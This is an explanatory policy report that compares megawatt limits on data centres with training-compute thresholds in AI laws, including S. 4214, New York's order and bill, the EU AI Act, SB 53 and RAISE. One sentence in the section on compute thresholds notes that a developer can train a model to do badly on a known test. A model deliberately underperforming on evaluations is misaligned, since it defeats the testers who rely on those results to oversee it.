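# Megawatt limits and training-compute limits as ways to draw the line in AI regulation

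## What megawatts and FLOP measure, and how to convert one into the other

Developers train modern AI models on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, which adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a very large body of text or other data. The biggest models take the most chips, electricity and arithmetic, so lawmakers who want to restrict only the largest AI projects can set a limit on any of several physical quantities. The quantity they choose determines which projects the law covers. The two in common use are the electrical capacity of a facility, measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, and the total arithmetic used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

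The drafter must also choose a number. Several recent bills on data centres use 20 MW. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, used 10^26. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the megawatt limit is stricter than the FLOP limits, but anyone who knows what chips a facility holds and how long they will run can convert megawatts into FLOP or the reverse.

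### Rates and totals

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 20 MW facility running at full load for an hour uses 20 megawatt-hours. The company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware, estimated that training the model emitted 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide, at 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour. That implies the training used roughly 314,000 megawatt-hours. At full load, a 300 MW site would use that much energy in about six weeks, and a 20 MW site in about 21 months.

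Computation also has both a rate and a total. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while the total arithmetic in a training run, usually called training compute, is measured in FLOP. The two abbreviations are often confused. Megawatts are comparable to FLOP/s because both measure rates, and megawatt-hours are comparable to FLOP because both measure totals. Much of the difference between the two kinds of rule arises because a megawatt limit restricts a rate, while a training-compute limit restricts a total.

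The drafter of a megawatt limit has to choose whether it applies to power capacity or average draw. Power capacity is the most electricity a facility can draw under its design or permit, and actual draw is usually lower. Epoch AI estimates that the large AI data centres it tracks average 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A 25 MW site that averages 70% of capacity draws 17.5 MW, so it would exceed a 20 MW limit on capacity but not one on average draw.

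Some of the electricity also goes to things other than the computers, mostly cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by its computers' use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* separates ordinary PUE, an average over time, from peak PUE, which is the facility's total power capacity divided by its computers' capacity. A capacity limit calls for peak PUE, which tends to be a little higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch's default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Under a 20 MW cap, the largest cloud companies could therefore supply 16.7 MW to their computers, and other operators 14.3 MW. Published rankings of data centres often give only the computers' share, called IT power, which has to be multiplied by PUE before it can be compared with a limit on the whole facility.

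### Counting the arithmetic

FLOP counts also depend on conventions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills in its model database, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations. It does not adjust for precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, although an H100, the NVIDIA chip behind most of the training compute in that database, does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

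For language models there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Of the six operations per parameter, two are for the forward pass, in which the model produces an output, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to correct it. Models known as mixtures of experts use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters count. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an openly documented run of this type, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and 18 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the European figure.

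Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, about two operations per active parameter per token. One answer takes little compute, but a popular model produces answers all day for years, often on the same kinds of chip that trained it. A megawatt limit covers both training and running models without distinguishing them. Training compute excludes running models and, as usually defined, also excludes the trial runs before the final one, which can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but probably took more in total once the experiments are included.

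### From megawatts to FLOP

The conversion has four steps. Divide the facility's power by PUE to get the power that reaches the computers. Divide that by the power per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network around it, to get the number of chips. Multiply by each chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips keep up in practice while they wait on memory and on each other. Then multiply by the length of the run in seconds. In one line:

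training compute = (facility power / PUE / power per chip) × peak chip speed × utilisation × time

For example, a 20 MW facility full of H100s has 16 MW for its computers, assuming a PUE of 1.25. At an assumed 1.4 kW per chip, that is enough for about 11,400 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation, together they sustain about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.2 million seconds, or about 26 days, and 10^26 FLOP takes about eight and a half months.

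The chip figures hold up fairly well. NVIDIA's standard server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for the other computing equipment in the building, which brings the total to 1.45 kW per chip. The example's 1.4 kW is therefore slightly low, which favors the developer. The example uses the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit peak is 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The data sheet lists twice that, but its figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that training runs seldom use.

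Utilisation is the most uncertain input. It is typically 30–50% for large runs, according to Epoch AI. With 1.45 kW per chip, a PUE of 1.4 and 30% utilisation, the 26 days in the example become 40, and with a PUE of 1.2 and 50% utilisation they become 20. So for a known chip and number format, the conversion is accurate to within about a factor of two. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation halves all the times in the example, and Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic.

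Clark's older calculation in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* is consistent with this. Clark found that 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million H100-hours with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. Spread over 11,400 chips, that is 127 days, half of the eight and a half months above. Clark did the calculation to estimate the price, which was about $69 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The H100 is no longer the newest chip. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that its successor platform, Vera Rubin, was ramping into full production, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that racks were running at four cloud companies by July. NVIDIA lists a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 8-bit training, which is nearly nine times the H100's speed per chip, but each chip also needs much more power. If a rack and its share of the network take 250 kW, then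 16 MW supports 64 racks, or about 4,600 chips. The 250 kW figure is an assumption and the least certain number in this version of the calculation.

| 20 MW facility, PUE 1.25, 40% utilisation | Chips | Sustained speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 11,400 | 4.5 × 10^18 | 26 days | 8.5 months |
| H100, 8-bit | 11,400 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 13 days | 4 months |
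| Rubin, 8-bit | 4,600 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 3.6 days | 5 weeks |

To convert FLOP into megawatts, the drafter has to set a deadline for the training run. Reaching 10^26 FLOP on H100s with 16-bit arithmetic takes a facility of about 57 MW if the run lasts 90 days, and about 19 MW if it lasts nine months. Limits of 20 MW and 10^26 FLOP are therefore roughly equivalent for the nine-month run, but changing the chip, the number format or the length of the run changes the equivalent power.

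### The largest sites and training runs in late 2026

Both 20 MW and 10^26 FLOP are small by the standards of the biggest facilities. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 MW of IT power, 78 times the 16 MW in the worked example. Next came Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, at 1,037 MW, and Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Epoch AI estimated these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and it reckons that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

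The ranking changes quickly. At the start of the same month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. It also included a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Ranking sites by computing capacity also gives a different order. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak 8-bit speed. Colossus 2 leads again with 1.475 million, but Abilene is second with 1.019 million and New Carlisle third with 818,000. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because the two sites use different chips. A megawatt limit meant to catch computing capacity would therefore rank these two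 sites in the wrong order.

At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 would reach 10^25 FLOP in under two and a half hours and 10^26 in about a day if the whole site were used to train one model. But owners may split a site between several uses. In a stock-market filing from May, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while renting capacity there to Anthropic.

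Much less is known about training runs than about buildings, because satellites cannot photograph a training run and most leading developers no longer publish the details. The largest run on record is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the higher of the two legal figures. Epoch AI grades that estimate "speculative", meaning it could be too high or too low by a factor of up to about thirty. However, Epoch AI classed its estimate for the previous model, Grok-3, as high-precision, and that figure is almost as large at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the Grok 4 estimate is probably the right order of magnitude. The same review counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

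Most of the more recent entries have no compute figure. In August 2026 the institute's table had none for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It listed 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model from April, just under the European line. Grok 4's total is best treated as a minimum for the current record. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the record had kept that pace since July 2025, the largest run would now be several times 10^27 FLOP.

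### What each limit leaves open

A megawatt limit doesn't restrict time, so a developer with a small site can train a large model by running it for longer. Hall's team planned to train the Marin model over about three months. Some 800 H100s at 40% utilisation, in a facility of about 1.4 MW, could match that pace, though Marin's actual hardware may differ. Epoch AI puts the point at which longer runs become inefficient at about nine months, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a long run. On the assumptions in the table, a 20 MW facility of Rubin chips would match Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in six months and pass 7 × 10^26 in nine. A rule that exempts facilities below 20 MW therefore leaves room for a slow training run larger than any on the public record.

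A training-compute limit has the opposite gap, since it does not restrict the size of facilities. The owner of Colossus 2 could in principle train a new model to just under 10^26 FLOP every day without exceeding the limit. A data centre that only runs finished models does no training, so it could grow to any size under such a rule.

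## The case for limiting the power capacity of facilities

A regulator can apply a megawatt limit while a data centre is still only a plan. The developer of a large data centre has to ask a utility for electricity, and usually a government for permits, before anyone trains or runs a model there, and these applications show the project's size. Training runs leave no comparable record. By the time a run exceeds a training-compute limit, the data centre has been built, equipped with chips and connected to the grid.

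In New York, paperwork shows how much power capacity developers are planning. By May 2026 they had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts (12,000 MW) of data centres to the state's grid, and more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Outsiders can also follow individual projects. The energy-data company Cleanview's tracker, *Data centers in New York* (2026), takes each building's power capacity from air permits, building permits, rezonings and utility filings, often before construction starts.

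Many of these projects will never open. *New York's data center pause may set a global precedent* (Judge, 2026) examined eight recent proposals in the state and found that three had collapsed after local opposition and only one had won approval. The queue is therefore a poor forecast of what developers will build, but this does not undermine the limit, which applies to each project when it comes up for a permit.

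The second argument is that megawatts track the harms that most sponsors of state bills care about, which are mainly local. When Food & Water Watch (2026) and allied groups urged New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to sign a bill with a 20 MW limit, they cited energy demand, grid reliability, utility bills, pollution, water, land and noise. Hochul herself said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a moratorium but called the idea "appropriate" because of what massive data centres had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states (Office of the Maine Governor, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).

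Megawatts come close to measuring harm to the grid directly. A utility has to provide enough wires and generation for the most a customer might draw, and its other customers may share the cost. It has to provide the same capacity for a 100 MW customer whether that customer is training a language model or streaming films. The 12 gigawatts in New York's queue equal about 30% of the state's existing grid capacity, by Judge's figures.

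A megawatt limit is a good way to protect the grid but a rougher way to limit the other harms. Emissions depend on how many megawatt-hours a facility uses and how the electricity is generated. Water use depends heavily on the cooling design, since evaporative cooling consumes far more water than a closed loop of the same power. Noise depends on the fans, the generators and how close the neighbours live. New York's legislators seem to have recognised this, because their bill would have the state study water, noise and land use separately.

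Third, a megawatt limit covers running models as well as training them. Sponsors of state bills need it to cover both because servers draw power either way. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote the main federal bill, wants both covered because of job losses. In the bill's findings, he quotes executives who expect AI to replace office and warehouse workers. Models displace workers when companies run them, so a limit on training alone would not stop existing models from spreading through the economy.

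### The definition in the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House bill with the same title and the same definition (H.R. 9442) in June. Either bill would stop the construction and upgrading of "artificial intelligence data centers" nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI safety, the distribution of AI's economic gains and the local effects of data centres, and expressly ends the moratorium.

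It is tempting to summarise this as a ban on new data centres above 20 MW. The summary is wrong in both directions. Leaving aside the conditions about location and ownership, the definition works like this:

covered = AI use "at scale" OR (more than 20 MW AND (20 kW to a rack OR liquid cooling))

Rack density is the number of kilowatts a site can deliver to one rack, the cabinet that holds servers. Liquid cooling here means carrying liquid to individual components or submerging the hardware in it. Systems that use chilled water only to cool the air in the room do not qualify.

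The 20 MW figure appears only in the second branch. The first has no megawatt floor, and the sponsors neither define "at scale" nor direct any agency to define it.

A 10 MW site that only trains models is too small for the second branch, so its racks and cooling are irrelevant, and whether it is covered depends on what "at scale" means. On the assumptions used earlier for a 20 MW facility, it would hold about 5,700 H100s and would reach the European figure of 10^25 FLOP in a little over seven weeks with 16-bit arithmetic. With Rubin chips and 8-bit arithmetic, it would need about a week. A regulator could reasonably call that scale, and the owner could answer that the site has less than 1% of the power of Colossus 2. The regulator probably has the better argument, because few organisations have trained a model that large, but a court might have to settle it.

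A 200 MW cloud site that stores files and hosts websites, with air cooling and a maximum of 15 kW per rack, would be ten times the size named in the bill. The second branch would still not cover it, because it fails both the rack test and the cooling test. The first branch would cover it only if customers used the site for AI at scale, which a cloud company that rents servers to thousands of customers may find hard to rule out. The rack test is also easy to meet, because it refers to "a single server rack". On a literal reading, one row of high-power racks would bring in the whole 200 MW site.

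A plain 20 MW cutoff would exempt the training site and cover the cloud site. S. 4214 would probably do the opposite, at least if the cloud company can keep large AI customers out.

The "at scale" branch also gives up some of the advantage of acting early. It applies to sites that "are used" for AI, and a site under construction is not yet in use, so a regulator would have to rely on the owner's stated plans, which can change. The second branch avoids this problem because the engineering drawings show the power capacity, the supply to each rack and the type of cooling.

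### New York's order and New York's bill

Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide moratorium on data centres, on 14 July 2026. The order covers facilities that house servers, computing or telecommunications equipment for handling data, whether or not they are used for AI, with exclusions for research, medical care and a few other uses. The threshold is 50 MW, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) describes the covered facilities as those that "consume or can consume" that much. The words "can consume" make this a limit on power capacity, so an owner cannot avoid it by promising to run the site at half load. The order therefore covers the 200 MW cloud site but not the 10 MW training site.

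The order's moratorium pauses only discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, such as those for wetlands, air, water and stormwater. Local zoning and building approvals continue, and Davis Wright Tremaine says a project that needs no discretionary permit from the department may be able to go ahead. Probably few projects above 50 MW could do so. Almost all data centres install diesel backup generators, according to Canary Media's *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback*, and a large bank of them is hard to build without some kind of air permit.

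Lawyers disagree about how long New York's pause on hyperscale data centers will last. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) puts it at up to one year. Davis Wright Tremaine ties its length to a statewide environmental review by the Department of Public Service and found no deadline for that review in the order. If that firm is right, the pause could run well past July 2027.

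Hochul also told the state's development agency to draw up a framework for what developers should offer host communities. Galaxy Research's *N.Y. Data Center Freeze Tests State's Leverage With Developers* (2026) describes a starting point of about $1 million per megawatt, so negotiations over a 250 MW site would start at about $250 million. Such a payment rises gradually with capacity, whereas a 50 MW threshold would treat projects of 49 MW and 51 MW entirely differently.

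The legislature had already passed a broader measure on 4 June, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), numbered A11560 in the Assembly and S10642 in the Senate. It has three thresholds, all based on peak demand:

- From 1 MW, a facility counts as a data centre and comes under energy-efficiency goals that the state would set.
- From 5 MW, its owner must get a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. The Business Council of New York State's *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, which opposes the bill, adds that construction workers on such projects must receive the wage rates that apply to public works.
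- From 20 MW, it is a "large data center". The Department of Environmental Conservation could not issue it new permits for a year, and afterwards it would face public hearings, separate utility rates and payments to its host community.

The bill's definition covers computing infrastructure, data processing, web hosting and streaming support. Like the order, it doesn't require that a facility be used for AI. It also covers facilities whose owners have only applied for electric, gas or water service, which allows the early intervention that supporters of megawatt limits want. Our 10 MW training site would be exempt from the one-year halt but subject to the renewable-energy rules.

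Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by 2 December, when Dalban (2026) described it in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* as still on its way to her desk. Judge wrote in August that she had vetoed it, but this looks like a mistake. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that she was still negotiating the bill with its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, when she issued the order.

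### The thresholds compared

Lawmakers and campaigners in other states have chosen similar thresholds. Maine's LD 307, which the governor vetoed, would have stopped permits for data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027 (Office of the Maine Governor, 2026). Maine House Democrats said it would bind municipalities as well as state agencies, so it would also have stopped local permits, which New York still allows. Ohio campaigners tried to put a ban with a 25 MW threshold on the ballot, but Galaxy Research reported that they had not gathered enough signatures and were aiming for 2027. Florida's SB 484 sets electricity and water rules for large data centres, with a threshold of 50 MW.

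| Measure | Threshold | What it restricts or requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 / H.R. 9442 (federal) | AI use "at scale", or more than 20 MW plus a rack or cooling test | Bans construction and upgrading | Introduced |
| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 MW | Pauses discretionary state environmental permits | In force |
| New York A11560 / S10642 | 1, 5 and 20 MW | Efficiency goals; renewable energy and wages; one-year permit halt | Passed, awaiting the governor |
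| Maine LD 307 | 20 MW | Halts state and municipal permits | Vetoed |
| Ohio ballot proposal | 25 MW | Bans larger data centres | Short of signatures, aiming for 2027 |
| Florida SB 484 | 50 MW | Electricity and water rules | Law |

The same number can mean different things in two of these rows. Florida counts the peak load that a customer expects in a month. FSU College of Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold* explains that this peak is the highest average load over any 15 minutes. A site with 60 MW of capacity and an expected peak of 45 MW would fall below Florida's line but above the line in New York's order. A smaller difference is that a site of exactly 20 MW is large enough for A11560 but not for S. 4214, which requires more than 20 MW.

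### Where the numbers came from

None of the sponsors seems to have published a calculation behind 20, 25 or 50 MW. The findings in S. 4214 include only one item about electricity, on a planned data centre in Louisiana, and don't explain either the 20 MW or the 20 kW figure. Hochul's staff told Axios that she chose an order over the bill because it was faster and because the bill raised complicated questions that needed more negotiation. Those reasons don't explain the choice of 50 MW.

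The drafters of A11560 probably took its 20 MW and 5 MW tiers from earlier New York bills. BillTrack50's *Accountability of Costs for Data Centers Act* (2025) summarises a bill from October 2025 that would have put facilities with a peak demand of 20 MW or more in their own class for utility rates, with a list of uses much like the one in A11560. In February 2026 Democrats in the legislature proposed a moratorium of at least three years, again at 20 MW (S&P Global, 2026). An earlier Assembly bill, A. 9086, would have required operators of planned 5 MW data centres to file disclosure reports. In June the Assembly's speaker, Carl Heastie, described A11560 as "a combination of a number of bills", according to WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). Sanders and the Maine legislators may have borrowed 20 MW from New York or arrived at it separately.

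The 20 MW threshold does not match its supporters' description of it. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) presents it as a limit on "hyperscale" facilities, the industry's word for the huge sites that serve the largest cloud and AI companies. Davis Wright Tremaine said hyperscale facilities typically exceed 100 MW, and Cleanview puts them in the hundreds of megawatts. A lawyer named Coates said in Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk Puts Dozens Of Projects In Crosshairs* that 20 MW was "a pretty low bar" that would catch nearly every new data centre. The threshold may suit a sponsor who wants every sizeable project to wait while the state studies the grid, but it is a poor way to single out the largest facilities.

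### Does it matter whether the limit is 20 or 50 MW?

Galaxy Research found only one planned project in New York between 20 and 50 MW, a 30 MW expansion in Orangeburg by the developer 1547 Critical Systems Realty. It accounts for less than 1% of planned capacity. Galaxy's parent company owns a data centre campus in Texas, so it has a stake in the subject, though this finding does not obviously favour the company's interests.

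Galaxy credits the count to Cleanview. Cleanview's public page, with data to 4 November, lists 48 data centres in New York on 35 campuses, 22 of them planned. But it shows sizes only in broad bands, the lowest being "under 200 MW", and only paying customers can see the exact figures, so other readers cannot check the count. The count is still plausible. S&P Global reported that 29 large projects, totalling 6,055 MW, were waiting to connect to New York's grid in July 2025, an average of just over 200 MW each. Those that Bisnow names are planned at 138, 300 and 500 MW.

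The finding may not hold outside New York. Canary Media mentions a 48 MW Microsoft data centre in the works in San Jose, so the band is not empty everywhere. More importantly, the finding may not hold for future projects. Galaxy counted projects in the week Hochul signed the order, and their developers had chosen the sizes before a 50 MW line existed, whereas a developer who starts today can choose 49 MW to stay below it.

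The choice between a 20 MW and a 50 MW limit makes little difference to a grid with 12 gigawatts in its queue, which was the concern of New York's sponsors. It matters more for Sanders's aim of restraining AI. On the earlier assumptions, a 49 MW facility of Rubin chips could match Grok 4's training compute in about two and a half months, compared with six for a 20 MW facility.

### Telling AI from other computing

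The main objection to megawatt limits is that electricity use does not distinguish AI from other computing. The Business Council raises a version of this objection to A11560. It expects the bill's definition to "inadvertently capture" large computing projects that do not function as data centres.

The objection is weak against the New York measures. Their sponsors want to protect the grid, and a 50 MW project strains the grid whatever it computes. Adding an AI test would exempt some of the load they are worried about. The objection is much stronger against S. 4214, because Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to restrain AI in particular. They use the rack and cooling tests to address this objection.

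Those tests should work because developers pack the chips that train a model close together, so that they can exchange data constantly. Dense packing concentrates the heat, and beyond a certain point air cannot carry it away fast enough. Racks of ordinary servers have traditionally drawn well under 20 kW. Two of NVIDIA's eight-H100 servers in one rack draw just over 20 kW, and a rack of Rubin chips, at the 250 kW assumed earlier, draws more than ten times the threshold. Almost any new site above 20 MW that a developer designs around the leading AI chips will therefore meet the test.

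An owner could avoid meeting either the rack test or the cooling test by putting one H100 server in each rack and cooling it with air. This would take more floor space and longer cables, but a 200 MW site built this way could hold about 114,000 H100s. Only the "at scale" branch could then cover the site, and at that size it surely would. This is the best argument for having both branches, because the vague one can cover sites designed to avoid the precise one.

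The tests are worse at excluding other kinds of computing. A liquid-cooled supercomputer above 20 MW would count as an AI data centre even if it only ran weather forecasts, and so would some bitcoin mines. The problem is bigger for cloud companies, because the rack test depends on what a building can deliver. A company that wires its new halls to accept either ordinary servers or AI servers will meet the test before installing a single AI chip. Cleanview does not label campuses as AI or non-AI, because most new ones can serve both purposes. In practice, the tests would identify buildings that could hold dense AI hardware, and much of the new cloud construction would probably count as AI data centres. That may be close to what the sponsors of a construction ban want, since an owner can replace the servers in a suitable building without building anything new.

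## The case for limiting the computation in a training run

A limit on training compute applies to models, so regulators don't have to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. A company that only stores files and hosts websites trains no models, so the limit exempts it, however large it is, and nobody has to inspect its racks. But permit applications don't record a model's training compute, and training compute is only indirectly connected to harm.

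*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, set out the case most fully. Both call training compute the best measure currently available for finding the models that deserve a regulator's attention, though neither argues for a ban.

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute can roughly indicate how risky a model is. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "only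 a very crude proxy for risk".

The link between loss and capability is especially uneven. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and this ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats such jumps as a reason to have a threshold. If nobody can tell in advance what the next very large model will be able to do, its size alone is a reason to examine it closely.

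A rule that regulated capability directly would depend on testing. Testers can only evaluate a model that already exists, they have no standard method, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. Developers can estimate training compute before a run, because they have to reserve the chips. After the run, a cloud company's bills record the chip-hours, so an outsider can estimate the total without seeing the model or its data. These bills partly make up for the lack of anything like a grid application, but a developer that trains in its own data centre has none.

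It is also hard to cut compute by a large amount without making the model worse. Small cuts matter much less. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could trim it to just under a limit of 10^26 and hardly notice the difference, so a FLOP limit, like a megawatt limit, gives some developers a reason to stay just below it.

Finally, the limit leaves out almost everyone who is not building a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its day. Chip time costs about $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP. University groups and most start-ups cannot afford that for one run. A lower limit would lose this advantage, since more than 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP when the Institute for Law and AI's article appeared.

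### The laws that use training compute

The European and state laws that use these numbers impose duties on developers. None of them forbids a company to train a large model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can still argue that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model under it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

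These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The power to restrict access is the closest to a ban, but crossing 10^25 FLOP does not by itself take a model off the market.

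California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its threshold is 10^26 operations of training computation. The law sets two levels of duty, according to the copy in AGORA's online archive, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Any developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

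New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 figure and revenue test. Large developers must register by that date, and the state attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch.

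One clause in New York's law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have made a payment towards the office's costs. Filing the form and paying the fee lifts the prohibition, whatever the size of the model.

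Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. The Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They also write that New York's law covers only models with more than $100 million in compute costs. There is no cost test in the current definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026), so they may be describing the 2025 version, which the legislature repealed and replaced.

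President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above that size, describe their security, and share the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general threshold was meant for future models, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported reaching it. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. By the time California adopted the 10^26 threshold, Grok-3 and Grok 4 were both well past it.

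| Rule | Training compute above | What it triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, enforceable since August |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Published reports, incident reports; risk plan for large developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus registration for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
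| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus audits for large developers from 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

The state laws may not last in this form. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The draft would also require large developers to disclose and address catastrophic risks, so, like the state laws, it relies on duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

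### How to count the FLOP

A developer can count from the model, with the formula given earlier, or from the chips' sustained speed and running time. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × 70 billion × 20 trillion = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 16% below the European line. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the run takes about 5.9 million H100-hours, or three weeks in the 20 MW facility described earlier. An outsider who saw only the bill for those hours would have to guess the utilisation. A guess of 30% gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a guess of 50% gives 1.05 × 10^25, so the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the line. The developer knows the parameters and tokens and can do much better.

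Deciding which computation to count is harder. So far the example covers only pre-training, the long run in which the model learns from its main body of data. Suppose also that 4 trillion of the training tokens were synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, and that this other model had 200 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, writing those tokens took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. After pre-training, the developer uses another 10%, or 0.84 × 10^24 FLOP, for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers).

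| Counting rule | What it includes | Total for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training only | 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| California and New York | Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU AI Act | All of these and synthetic data | 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP |

The model exceeds 10^25 only under the European count. The Act's preamble includes computation from all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and names synthetic data and fine-tuning as examples. The two state laws mention neither synthetic data nor distillation, a technique for training one model on another's outputs.

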